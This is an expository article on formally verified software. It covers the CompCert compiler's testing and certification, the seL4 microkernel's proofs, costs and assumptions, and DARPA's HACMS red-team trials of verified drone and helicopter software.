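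The researchers reported more than 325 errors, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC errors serious enough to block a release. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

CompCert had errors too. Six miscompilations came from its front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1, but the compiled code returned false. Two other errors occurred because the formal description of the PowerPC omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, and CompCert generated larger numbers. The assembler rejected them, so no faulty program resulted. Partly because of these bug reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

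The researchers then tested CompCert's early 2011 development version for about six CPU-years (equivalent to one processor running for six years) and found no miscompilation. CompCert was the only compiler they tested with this result, and it had none of the errors they found in the optimising passes of all the others.

This is good evidence, because the testers were independent and the same method had found errors in every other compiler tested. But the six CPU-years of testing did not cover fractional numbers, text strings, recursion or dynamic memory, because Csmith did not yet generate programs that used them.

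After CompCert 2.0 came out, Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, ran a million random programs through it and another million through version 2.1, and again found no miscompilation. GCC and Clang, a C compiler built on LLVM, made only one error between them in the same runs, but he had switched off their optimisations. He wrote that they would miscompile a few programs in every million with optimisation on. CompCert's advantage is therefore that it can optimise without introducing errors. Leroy replied that Csmith had exposed "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which the new version stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows the compiler to stop, so proving it could not have exposed these cases.

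### What remains trusted

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything outside the proof that could still lead to wrong code. It covers the official releases and two research variants.

| Trusted part | What must be true of it | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coq's kernel | It accepts only valid proofs | About one critical bug a year in Coq, with no known effect on CompCert |
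| Coq's extractor and the OCaml language | They turn the verified compiler into a program that does the same thing | None known to cause wrong code |
| Preprocessing, elaboration and the definition of C | The compiler takes the source text to mean what the standard prescribes | A few rare cases, such as an array one byte too short |
| The definition of assembly code | It describes the processor correctly | Several wrong entries |
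| Expansion and printing of instructions | The text matches the verified result | Most of the errors |
| Assembler and linker | They turn the text into the right machine code | None reported |
| Conventions for calling other code | Code from other compilers follows the same ones | None reported |
| Run-time library | It behaves as the proof assumes, for instance by never running out of memory | None reported |

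Some of CompCert's unverified parts have shrunk over time. CompCert has had a verified parser since 2014 and a verified type checker since 2015. AbsInt sells a separate tool, Valex, that compares the finished machine code with CompCert's output, though only for PowerPC programs.

None of the errors were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands shorthand instructions into real ones and prints them. In one case, this code printed the arguments of a rarely used instruction in the wrong order. In another, a routine for copying memory produced wrong code, without warning, on four processor families. Monniaux and Boulmé regard these as common software mistakes and recommend systematic testing. They note that academics pay much more attention to the extractor and extra axioms, where nobody has found an error that affected CompCert.

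An error in an assumption can also stay harmless for years. Some shorthand instructions overwrite registers that the formal description did not list as overwritten. CompCert kept nothing important in those registers, so its output seems to have been correct. But if a developer had added a common optimisation that relied on one of them, the compiler could have produced wrong code, "though all proofs would go through".

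The definition of C also limits how CompCert can be combined with other proofs. Theorems about a C program and its compiler together imply a theorem about the machine code only if both use the same definition of C. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, on why his team does not rely on CompCert. The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle, which uses a different logic from CompCert's, and he could not be certain that the two projects make the same assumptions about C.

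### From proof to certification

CompCert was first released publicly in March 2008, according to the project's news page. Airbus was an early experimenter and, according to Leroy and colleagues, used CompCert to compile an entire flight-control program, about 4 MB of assembly code. The resulting code was smaller and had better guaranteed limits on running time. The Technical University of Munich also used CompCert for flight-control software. AbsInt says a safety pilot in the university's research aircraft can disconnect the computer at any moment and fly with the original mechanical controls.

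In June 2014 Inria licensed CompCert to AbsInt, which announced the following year that it would sell commercial licences and provide support. Customers needed features beyond the proof, such as the ability to inspect a running program with a debugger, so the developers made the compiler include the necessary information in its compiled code.

MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, qualified CompCert in November 2017 for a nuclear energy project. Qualifying a tool means showing, under an industry's rules, that it can be relied on for a particular purpose. In AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, MTU reports that its processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler. Verification brought speed as well as assurance, probably because cautious industries had previously used so little optimisation.

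In early 2026 AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, qualified CompCert for a new onboard computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72, a family of regional turboprop aircraft. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* describes this as the first time that using a compiler could earn certification credit for critical avionics software. Credit means that the applicant may drop, reduce or automate some of the checks that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, would otherwise require. Formal verification of the source code can now replace certain tests of the compiled code. Other tests remain, and the announcement gives no figure for the testing saved.

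The Association for Computing Machinery's award announcement, reposted by INDES, dates the start of CompCert to 2005. The credit came in 2026, 21 years later, or about 22 going by Leroy's remark in 2009 that the work had been going on for five years. Nearly 18 of those years came after the first public release, so most of the wait followed the original proof. That time was spent partly on supporting more of the language and more processors and improving optimisation, and partly on satisfying industries that had no established way to give credit for a proof. The figure of six person-years dates from 2016 and does not include the work for the 2026 qualification, which the project's news page calls "a huge effort".

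## seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof, 2004 to 2014

seL4 is a microkernel, the privileged core of an operating system. A fault there can damage any program on the machine, because no other software can contain it. Researchers at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, and at UNSW in Sydney ran a pilot project from late 2004. They began the main design and proof in April 2005, and by July 2009 they had proved that the C code meets its specification. Over the next few years they added proofs about security and about the compiled machine code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe all of this work together.

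In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. But it was hard to verify for its size. A kernel's specification has to cover every service, and the services share so much data that a change in one can break another. The CompCert compiler, by contrast, has a specification that fits in a sentence, and its passes are separate enough to prove one at a time.

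### What the kernel does

seL4 keeps programs apart and gives them controlled ways to communicate. File systems, network software and almost all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel itself provides threads (sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor), address spaces (which determine the memory a program can reach) and messages between programs.

A program needs a *capability* for almost everything it asks of the kernel. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and gives its holder certain rights over it. A program might hold one capability to read a page of memory and another to send messages to a printer driver. The kernel has six system calls, which are the requests a program can make to it, and all of them require a capability except the one that gives up the processor.

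seL4 also leaves the allocation of memory to the programs above it. At start-up it hands capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which can share them out. A program that wants a new thread must give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's records. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and no program can use up another's share by making requests.

### Designing for proof

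Earlier verified kernels were slow. According to Klein and colleagues, a group at UCLA in the 1970s simplified its kernel so much for the proof that it ran about ten times slower, and Verisoft accepted a slowdown of about a hundred times. The seL4 team wanted a kernel that people would use in real products, so it had to find simplifications that would not slow the kernel much.

Kernel programmers usually start from the hardware and aim for speed, while people who write proofs prefer simple models that hide the hardware. The seL4 team had both groups work from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The programmers wrote the prototype and ran real programs on it with a simulated processor. A translator turned it into definitions in Isabelle/HOL, so the proof could begin before the final code existed. The prototype could not be the final kernel because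 Haskell needs supporting software that is much larger than seL4 and reclaims memory in a way that does not suit real-time systems. The programmers rewrote it by hand in C, which took about two person-months.

Several other decisions limit how many things can happen at once. seL4 runs with interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) mostly off. If interrupts could stop the kernel at any instruction, the proof would have to consider everything that might happen before the kernel resumed. In the few operations that can take a long time, such as deleting an object, the code looks for waiting interrupts at chosen points. If it finds one, the kernel puts its data into a consistent state, abandons the operation, handles the interrupt and then restarts the operation, repeating all its checks. The verified version also uses only one processor core.

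Most calls have two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, then carries out the request, which can no longer fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo half-finished work, and the team never had to prove that it would do so correctly. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including pointers to local variables, `goto` and calls through function pointers.

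The usual measure of a microkernel's speed is the number of processor cycles it needs to deliver an empty message. On the same ARM test board, the verified seL4 took 227 cycles, about 10% more than the 206 taken by OKL4 2.1, a related kernel with a message routine in hand-written assembly.

The limits on interruption hurt performance more. The team calculated that an interrupt might have to wait up to 481 microseconds, although the longest wait it measured was 95. The waits claimed for commercial real-time systems are typically a few microseconds, but most of those systems offer no memory protection, and Klein and colleagues doubt claims that rest mainly on testing. They accept that they may have given up some worst-case speed to make the proof possible.

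### One call through three descriptions

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. Suppose thread P (priority 7) calls the kernel to wait for a message, but none has arrived. P has to stop, so the kernel must choose another thread to run. Q (priority 5) and R (priority 3) are both ready.

The *abstract specification* describes what each call does, using sets, lists and functions. It allows the next thread to be any member of the set of threads that can run, here {Q, R}, or the idle thread, a special thread for when there is nothing to do.

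The *executable specification*, which comes from the Haskell prototype, specifies how the kernel chooses a thread. It has a queue of threads for each priority and searches the queues from the highest priority down. In the original design, a thread that stopped to wait for a message stayed in its queue, because it would often be ready again soon. The search therefore finds P first, removes it from the queue because it cannot run, and goes on to Q. The kernel runs Q, which is one of the three outcomes that the abstract specification allows.

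The *C code* performs the same search on an array of queues, each a linked list of thread records in memory.

The proof has to cover every possible arrangement of threads and every call. It uses simulation, as CompCert's does, but it follows the more detailed description step by step, because the abstract one may allow several outcomes. Writing *R*(*σ*, *s*) when an abstract state *σ* matches a more detailed state *s*, the team proved:

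> If *R*(*σ*, *s*) holds and the detailed kernel can move from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract kernel can move from *σ* to some *σ*′ for which *R*(*σ*′, *s*′) holds.

In the example, *s*′ is the state in which P has left its queue and Q is running, and *σ*′ is the abstract state in which Q is running. The team proved one theorem of this kind relating the executable specification to the abstract one, and another relating the C code to the executable specification. Together they imply that the C code refines the abstract specification. In the proof, user programs can do anything to the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It also shows that the kernel never crashes and that every call finishes.

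A kernel that always ran the idle thread would satisfy the scheduling part of the abstract specification. The executable specification rules this out by fixing the order in which the scheduler searches for a thread to run, and the C code refines that specification too. Anyone who wants to know whether urgent threads run first therefore has to read the executable specification.

### What every call must preserve

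The search for the next thread is safe only if every entry in a queue is a real thread. If the kernel deleted a thread and reused its memory but left its entry in a queue, the search would read unrelated data as if they were a thread. The team therefore proved that each queue entry points to a thread record and that the links between neighbours agree in both directions. This is an *invariant*, a property that is true before and after every kernel call.

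Suppose the kernel removes thread P from its queue, where it is between threads O and S. The kernel has to change O's forward link to point to S, and S's backward link to point to O. Between the two changes, the invariant is false. No interrupt handler can run then, because interrupts are off, so the proof only has to show that the invariant holds again by the end of the call. But any other kernel code that writes to memory might damage the list, so the team also had to prove that every other operation preserves the invariant.

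By 2014 the team had proved more than 150 invariants. Proving them took about 80% of the effort in the proof between the abstract and executable specifications, and showing that the two correspond took about 20%.

Some of the hardest invariants justify shortcuts. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must know that nothing anywhere still refers to an object in that region. Searching the whole memory would take too long. seL4 has a tree that records which capabilities derive from which, and it checks only whether the region's own capability has any children. Simplified, the argument that this is enough goes as follows:

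1. Every object that contains references to other objects has a capability somewhere.
2. Any capability for an object inside the region is a descendant of the region's capability.
3. If the region's capability has no children, there are therefore no capabilities for objects inside it, and by the first step none of those objects contains references.
4. References in seL4 can be followed back: if *x* refers to *y*, then *y* contains a way to find *x*. Since the objects in the region contain no references, nothing refers to them.

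The check is a quick comparison of pointers. To prove it safe, the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves each of these facts.

### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof covered seL4's C code and assumed that GCC would compile it correctly. To remove that assumption, the team first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness. The verified kernel crashed when compiled with CompCert, because the scripts for linking its compiled parts relied on assumptions about GCC that the C standard does not guarantee. This was easy to fix, but seL4 also converts integers into pointers, which the standard leaves undefined, so CompCert's theorem would not apply to it.

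The team therefore compared the machine code with the C code directly. One tool translates each function's machine code into logic, using a formal model of the ARM processor that the model's developers had tested against real chips. Another tool uses two automatic solvers to prove, function by function, that the machine code refines the C. At a moderate level of optimisation, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly, which the team already assumed to be correct. The result fits logically with the earlier theorems, but they do not form a single theorem inside Isabelle, because the new result depends on the solvers and the tools around them.

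The 227-cycle figure comes from a more optimised build, for which the tools succeeded on 214 of 266 functions. At both optimisation levels they failed on the *fastpath*, a hand-tuned routine for the most common messages, because it contains hardware instructions that the ARM model lacks. Messages through the fastpath took 38% more cycles at the moderate level than at the higher level. In 2014, users therefore had to choose between a build with speed close to OKL4's and one with the more complete proof about machine code.

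### Integrity and confidentiality

The abstract specification describes every kernel call, but a reader can't easily tell from it whether one program could tamper with another. The team proved two further theorems to answer that question. Both start from a *policy*, which groups the programs and kernel objects in a system under labels and lists the rights each label has over the others.

*Integrity* means that a program can change only what the policy allows it to change. Suppose a mail program and a password manager run side by side, with no shared memory or way to send each other messages. The theorem guarantees that the mail program cannot alter the password manager's memory, whatever code it runs or calls it makes. A companion theorem, *authority confinement*, guarantees that the mail program cannot acquire rights beyond the policy, so the same reasoning applies to its next call.

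*Confidentiality* means that a program can obtain only the information the policy allows. This is harder to state, because reading data does not change it. The definition compares two runs of the system that start with different passwords but with everything the mail program may observe identical. After each run takes one step, what the mail program can observe must still be identical. Otherwise, the difference could reveal something about the passwords.

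Refinement preserves integrity, so the team could prove integrity for the abstract specification and apply the result to the C code without further work. Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality. For example, a specification might allow a public variable to be either 0 or 1. A program that sets it to 0 when a secret variable is non-zero, and to 1 otherwise, correctly refines that specification but reveals whether the secret is zero. The team therefore had to write a second version of the abstract specification that removed every choice whose outcome a program could observe.

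The team also had to replace the kernel's scheduler, because the original could reveal information by letting the activity of one group of programs affect when another ran. The new scheduler gives each group its turn in a fixed order. Confidentiality also requires system builders to turn off all interrupts except the timer's, so drivers must keep checking their devices for new data.

### Defects that the proofs found

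| Stage | What the team found or changed |
| --- | --- |
| Testing, student projects and an early port, before verification of the C code began in earnest | 16 defects in the C code |
| Proof between the abstract and executable specifications | About 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, about half of them for errors in algorithms or design |
| Proof between the C code and the executable specification | 144 defects in the C code, and 54 more changes to make the proof easier |
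| Proof of the fastpath | A small number of defects in rare cases |
| Comparison of C with machine code | No compiler errors, but some harmless differences in how the tools interpreted C |

Typical design errors were missing checks on input from user programs, or side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. The defects in the C code were simpler, mostly typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero instead. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

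The 160 defects in the C code amount to about 18 per thousand lines. The code was new and had little testing, so this rate doesn't show what verification would find in finished software. Thorough testing would probably have caught many of the 144 defects that verification found. The executable specification is more telling, because the team had tested it fairly well and it still contained a surprising number of simple mistakes when the proof began.

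### Counting the person-years

Published figures for the effort differ because they count different things. Klein and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Designing, documenting, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, libraries and the formal definition of C | 9 |
| Writing the abstract specification and importing the executable one | 0.5 |
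| Proof between the abstract and executable specifications | 8 |
| Proof between the C code and the executable specification | 3 |
| Proof of the fastpath | 0.4 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof about the machine code | 2 |
| A language for describing how a system is set up, with its proof | 2 |

The commonly quoted totals correspond to different parts of this table:

- **11 person-years** covers the two proofs that connect the C code to the abstract specification. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses this figure and notes that it leaves out reusable frameworks.
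- **12 person-years** is the figure for "the kernel verification itself" that Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives. It is probably the same work plus the half-year on specifications, rounded up.
- **20 person-years** also includes the nine spent on general tools and libraries.
- **25 person-years** includes building the kernel. Klein adds that it also covers exploratory work and models that the team later did not use.

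The 31.2 person-years that Huang and colleagues list for seL4 is exactly the sum of the whole table.

Excluding later proofs, verification took about nine times as much work as building the kernel. The 2009 proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 7,500 verified lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio for CompCert was between five and seven, though the figures are not strictly comparable. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes the 200,000 lines as manually written, but the team's article *seL4* states that they include general libraries and tool-generated proofs.

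The security proofs are the best evidence that the work on functional correctness was worthwhile. Proving integrity and authority confinement took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a proof directly about the C code would have taken at least ten times the effort. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, half of which went into changing the scheduler and specifications and repairing the earlier proofs.

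### What it would cost to do again

The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same methods, would take 6 person-years, or 8 including building the kernel. Klein suggested 8 to 10 for the same team. These estimates assume people who already have the tools and experience.

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its original proof at $362 per line of code, and the security proofs at another $78. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. Even level 7, the highest, does not require a proof about the code. On this comparison, seL4 achieved stronger assurance for less than half the cost.

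The developers made these comparisons themselves, and some authors had a commercial interest. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics, repeats the $362 figure and concludes that cost "is no longer a barrier to security". General Dynamics planned to use seL4 in its products.

The dollar figures are also less consistent than they look. Klein gives slightly under $350 per line for 12 person-years, while the 2014 paper gives $362 per line for 22.7 person-years, so the two must assume very different costs for a year's work. The estimated cost of repeating the work is $127 per line in the 2014 paper, about $200 in the white paper and about $230 in Klein's.

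Klein concedes that the comparison with certification is "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria deal mostly with security properties and verification is only one part of certifying a product. But he argues that verification is the most expensive part, and that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property. Both arguments are reasonable, but the $1,000 figure is still a rule of thumb, and nobody had taken seL4 through certification to find out what the rest would cost.

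Klein and colleagues also claim that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software. They compare the estimated 8 person-years needed to repeat the project with the 4 that a standard cost model predicts for an unverified kernel of seL4's size. The team actually built its kernel in 2.2 person-years, which would make the ratio closer to four.

### What the proof assumed

The original proof relied on several things that the team had not verified:

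| Assumption | Later progress |
| --- | --- |
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | The proof about machine code removed this at moderate optimisation, but users must trust the tools that carried it out |
| About 600 lines of assembly are correct | None by March 2026 |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The team had verified the design of an earlier version, but the code remained outside the proof in March 2026 |
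| The processor works as its makers describe | Formal models of processors make the assumption more precise but don't show that a chip follows them |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | By 2014 the team still relied on testing for this |
| Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | In 2014 the security proofs still assumed that direct memory access was off |

The assumption about devices matters in practice because many devices use *direct memory access*, which lets them write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty network driver could tell its device to overwrite the kernel, and the kernel's checks would not stop it. Trustworthy Systems therefore tells system builders that drivers for such devices must be verified too, and describes work on using hardware to restrict which memory the devices can access. Without that hardware, a driver outside the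 kernel can still be part of the trusted computing base.

Another gap in the confidentiality theorem is that the models do not represent time, so it does not rule out a program inferring a secret from how long an operation takes. According to Heiser, work on timing and on verification for several cores was still in progress in 2026.

The developers report on the seL4 website that they have found no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but have found small defects in every category of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code. Though self-reported, this pattern is what one would expect if the proof is sound and the remaining risk is in its assumptions.

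The security theorems also assume that the system starts in a state that matches its policy. The team wrote a program that sets up a system from a formal description. They proved the program's design correct, but by 2014 had not done the same for its C code.

Even if the kernel is correct and the system starts correctly, some programs need enough authority to do harm. Klein's example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time and must never let information pass between them. Copies of Linux, each about a million lines, handle the network traffic. No copy has access to both networks, so nobody has to verify Linux. But one program of about 2,000 lines switches between the networks by deleting the old copy of Linux, clearing the network cards and giving a new copy access to the other network. This program needs its own proof because it could connect both networks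 by mistake, and the kernel would correctly carry out its requests.

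## HACMS, DARPA's test of verified software in aircraft, 2012 to 2026

The seL4 proof showed that a verified kernel can keep programs apart, but a vehicle runs far more software than its kernel. In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program to find out whether formal methods could make whole vehicles much harder to hack. *Formal methods* are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking software. They range from proofs of functional correctness to much weaker checks, which makes some of DARPA's claims about HACMS easy to misread.

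Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed HACMS, explain the motive for it in *The HACMS program*. In 2011 researchers replaced a car's software without touching the car. One of their methods used a song on a CD, with extra data that overflowed a block of memory in the car's CD player and let them run their own code. DARPA hypothesized that software built with formal methods would be free of many such errors. It had some confidence in this because seL4 and CompCert already existed.

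HACMS covered cars as well as aircraft. Its aircraft group, the Air Team, consisted of Boeing, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota, the software company Galois, and Data61 (formerly NICTA), home of the seL4 team. The accounts published by DARPA and these researchers give no official budget for the program, so the cost of securing one aircraft is unknown.

### An open quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter

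The researchers first tried their tools on an open-source quadcopter that everyone in the program could study. Boeing engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests. Only people with ties to Boeing had access to the helicopter.

A red team of professional hackers attacked both aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. They had the source code and design documents, and Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they also took part in design meetings. Under the rules, attackers knew everything about a vehicle but could reach it only remotely, and the hardware was assumed to work correctly. In later phases, the red team could also start an attack from inside the aircraft.

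*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes two limits on what the Air Team tried to guarantee. The aircraft obeys any command from an authorised user, even one that would crash it, because the designers did not want to restrict what a military operator may do. An attacker who steals an operator's identity therefore gets the same powers. The aircraft also can't prevent radio jamming, so the team could only require it to reject unauthorised commands, act promptly on authorised ones that arrive, and follow a safe routine if it loses contact.

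### The parts and what the team proved about each

Each aircraft has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors or rotor, and the mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera.

When the ground station orders the quadcopter to turn north, a radio component on the mission computer receives the encrypted message and passes it to a cryptography component, which checks that it came from the ground station. If it did, the cryptography component sends the order to the driver for the cable to the flight computer, which turns the aircraft. The camera software runs on Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The camera software can reach the rest of the system only by sending messages to the cryptography component.

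Only the cryptography component can send anything to the cable's driver, so every order must pass that component's check. It is also the only component that holds the keys. An attacker who controls the camera software therefore can't forge an order, provided that the kernel enforces the boundaries and the cryptography component works correctly.

| Part | What the team proved | What the proof left open |
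| --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 kernel | The C code meets its specification, and programs stay isolated except through permitted channels | Hardware, timing, and some versions of the kernel |
| Flight and communication code in Ivory, a special programming language | The code has no memory errors | Whether the code does the right thing |
| Message handling on the quadcopter | It drops every malformed or unauthenticated message, and every valid message that arrives eventually takes effect | Whether the encryption is strong, and whether messages arrive |
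| Model of how the parts connect | Requirements for the whole system follow from requirements on its parts | Whether the simplest parts meet their own requirements |
| Generated code that carries messages between components | For one type of connection, a call to another component has the same effect as a direct call | Other types of connection, and most of the tool that builds the system |
| Geofence on the helicopter, which keeps it inside a set area | The code is functionally correct | Anything the helicopter does inside the area |

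Galois designed Ivory to replace C, which makes it easy to write past the end of an array, as happened in the CD attack. Ivory code compiles to C, but the language leaves out the features that cause most of these errors. Its arrays have a fixed length, its pointers always point to something, and programmers can't do arithmetic on them. The Air Team rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight control in Ivory, along with critical control and communication functions of the helicopter.

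To model the connections, the team used AADL, a language for describing a system's components and the links between them. In a tool called AGREE, each component has a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. If *A* is what the designers assume about the system's surroundings, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the components' contracts, and *G* is the guarantee for the whole system, AGREE tries to prove:

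> *A* and *C*₁ and … and *C*ₙ ⟹ *G*

If an AGREE check fails, it may produce a counterexample, a scenario in which every component satisfies its contract but the system violates its guarantee. On the helicopter, the team applied AGREE to a protocol that lets several ground stations share control. One station might have permission only to point the camera, while another can change the route. The team verified that the helicopter, as modelled, does not act on messages from a station without the necessary authority.

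AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components satisfy their contracts. Engineers have to establish this by other means, and Cofer and colleagues list testing as one of them. A theorem about the whole system can therefore depend on a component that engineers have only tested.

Other parts had no proof. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of its hardware. The team accepted this because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, says that the link from the individual theorems to the security of the whole aircraft "remains informal". The seL4 team thought an end-to-end theorem was feasible but had not proved one.

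### The 80,000 lines

DARPA's online case study *HACMS* reports that researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". It also defines high-assurance software as functionally correct, so a reader could easily conclude that the team had proved 80,000 lines functionally correct, roughly ten times as much code as in seL4.

Fisher and colleagues, who managed the program, claim less. They write that the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance code" at the end of the first phase, and that the team had proved the code memory-safe and proved the two properties of message handling. Much of the new code was in Ivory. According to the seL4 team's article, Ivory alone gives assurance that code is robust and won't crash, but not high assurance that it is functionally correct. If a programmer reversed a sign, so that the quadcopter tilted left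 when it should tilt right, the code would still be memory-safe.

A rough calculation supports this. Proving 80,000 lines at the rate of the seL4 proof would take well over 100 person-years, but the Air Team delivered its first rebuilt quadcopter after 16 months.

The 80,000 lines are still an achievement, because attackers rely heavily on memory errors. But the team removed those errors mainly by choosing a restrictive language, which takes much less work than writing a proof about each routine. The figure therefore shows that a modest guarantee can cover this much code, but it is little evidence that proofs of functional correctness could.

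### The attacks

| Test | Attackers' access | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both aircraft, start of program | Source code, documents and the vehicles | Six weeks | Attackers took control of both |
| Quadcopter, end of phase 1 | Source code and documents, with wireless attacks only | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Both aircraft, end of phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the camera's Linux system | Six weeks | Attackers wrecked the camera software but could not get out of it or disturb the flight |
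| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Source code, documents, control of the camera system and an infected USB device | During the flight | Attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely |
| Quadcopter at DEF CON, August 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | No break-in |

In the first test, the red team connected to the quadcopter in mid-air, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew it themselves. They compromised the original helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory problems in other companies' components. According to the seL4 team, the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

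The flight test included two attacks. In the first, a maintenance device plugged into the flight log's USB socket carried a virus meant to spread to other software and disable the camera. In the second, malicious camera software, simulating tampering by a supplier, tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither attack achieved its goal. Published accounts differ on who was aboard. The seL4 team's article describes a single safety pilot who never touched the controls, while DARPA's case study describes two test pilots at the controls.

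Gernot Heiser (2021), seL4's lead designer, announced on the seL4 mailing list that DARPA had invited people at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, to attack the quadcopter and that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". In that short message, he did not say how many people tried, for how long, or whether they had the source code. The trial therefore adds little evidence to the red team's results.

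Attackers could still jam the rebuilt aircraft's radio, destroy its camera software and send false data from the camera to the component that manages the mission. The network component was ordinary C code. An attacker who took it over could alter or inject packets, but could not turn them into valid orders without the keys.

### Why the attacks failed

The red team's failure is informative because the same people had easily broken into the original versions of both vehicles. They also knew the new design in detail, and in later tests they started with control of part of the machine. Few commercial products are tested this severely.

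But the Air Team changed many things at once. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, and the new one checked where every command came from. The helicopter's original mission software was a single large application, and Boeing split it into isolated parts. These changes would have stopped some of the early attacks even without proofs. To measure what the proofs contributed, DARPA would have needed another aircraft with the same design but unverified software, and the published accounts do not describe one. The results are evidence for the combination of redesign, safer languages and a verified kernel.

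The red team's attacks, like any test, covered only a few cases, while the proof of isolation covers them all if its assumptions hold. But a red team can find a false assumption, such as a connection that the designers forgot, and the seL4 team valued the tests for this reason. Six weeks without a break-in suggests that no such mistake was easy to find, though a government's hackers might still find one in two years.

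Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which calls the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". The testers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components they assessed. DARPA's case study makes the stronger claim that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition.

That guarantee depended on the version of seL4 in use. By the time of the seL4 team's article, the complete set of proofs applied to one family of ARM processors. For a version with hardware support for virtual machines, the proof covered functional correctness but not the security theorems. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. seL4 could run on x86, but the article does not include it among the processors with a proof. If Boeing kept that processor, the red team attacked a version of seL4 similar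 to the verified one, whose isolation was well designed and well tested but not proved.

### Proving a small core to contain the rest

HACMS is the best-known trial of the strategy in Klein's example of the two secret networks, where a small verified core confines software that then doesn't need to be verified. The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++ and ran on Linux, which is far larger, so verifying all of this code was not feasible.

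The seL4 team compares the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, and describes a simplified version of what Boeing did:

1. Put the entire mission system, including Linux, in one virtual machine on top of seL4. This adds no security, but it makes the later steps possible.
2. Split the system into separate virtual machines, one for communicating with the ground and one for navigating by camera, with a shared network component. Allow only the messages they need.
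3. Rewrite the security-critical parts (communication, cryptography and mission management) as small programs that run directly on seL4. Leave the camera on Linux.
4. Assess the whole system from the strength of each part and of the walls between them.

The kernel proof took years, but Boeing could use the kernel without proving it again. For a new vehicle, most of the cost then comes from the redesign and the few parts that need high assurance. The paper concludes that engineers can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, but this is hard to check without a budget for the program.

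The seL4 team writes that this strategy works only for properties the architecture itself can enforce, with help from at most a few small trusted components. The strategy becomes less effective if the trusted components are numerous or large, or if the connections change while the system runs. The architecture can prevent the camera software from sending orders to the flight computer, because that depends on which components can communicate, but it can't ensure that the camera software identifies objects correctly. The mission manager does check the data it receives from the camera, but such a check is more likely to catch an impossible position than a plausible but false one.

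The geofence, which the team added in the third phase, is a different form of containment. It monitors the helicopter's position and overrides any behaviour that would take it outside its permitted area, whether the cause is an attacker or an ordinary bug. It doesn't need to identify the cause, so it can be small enough to verify. Someone still has to choose a boundary that keeps people safe, and the helicopter can still do harm inside it.

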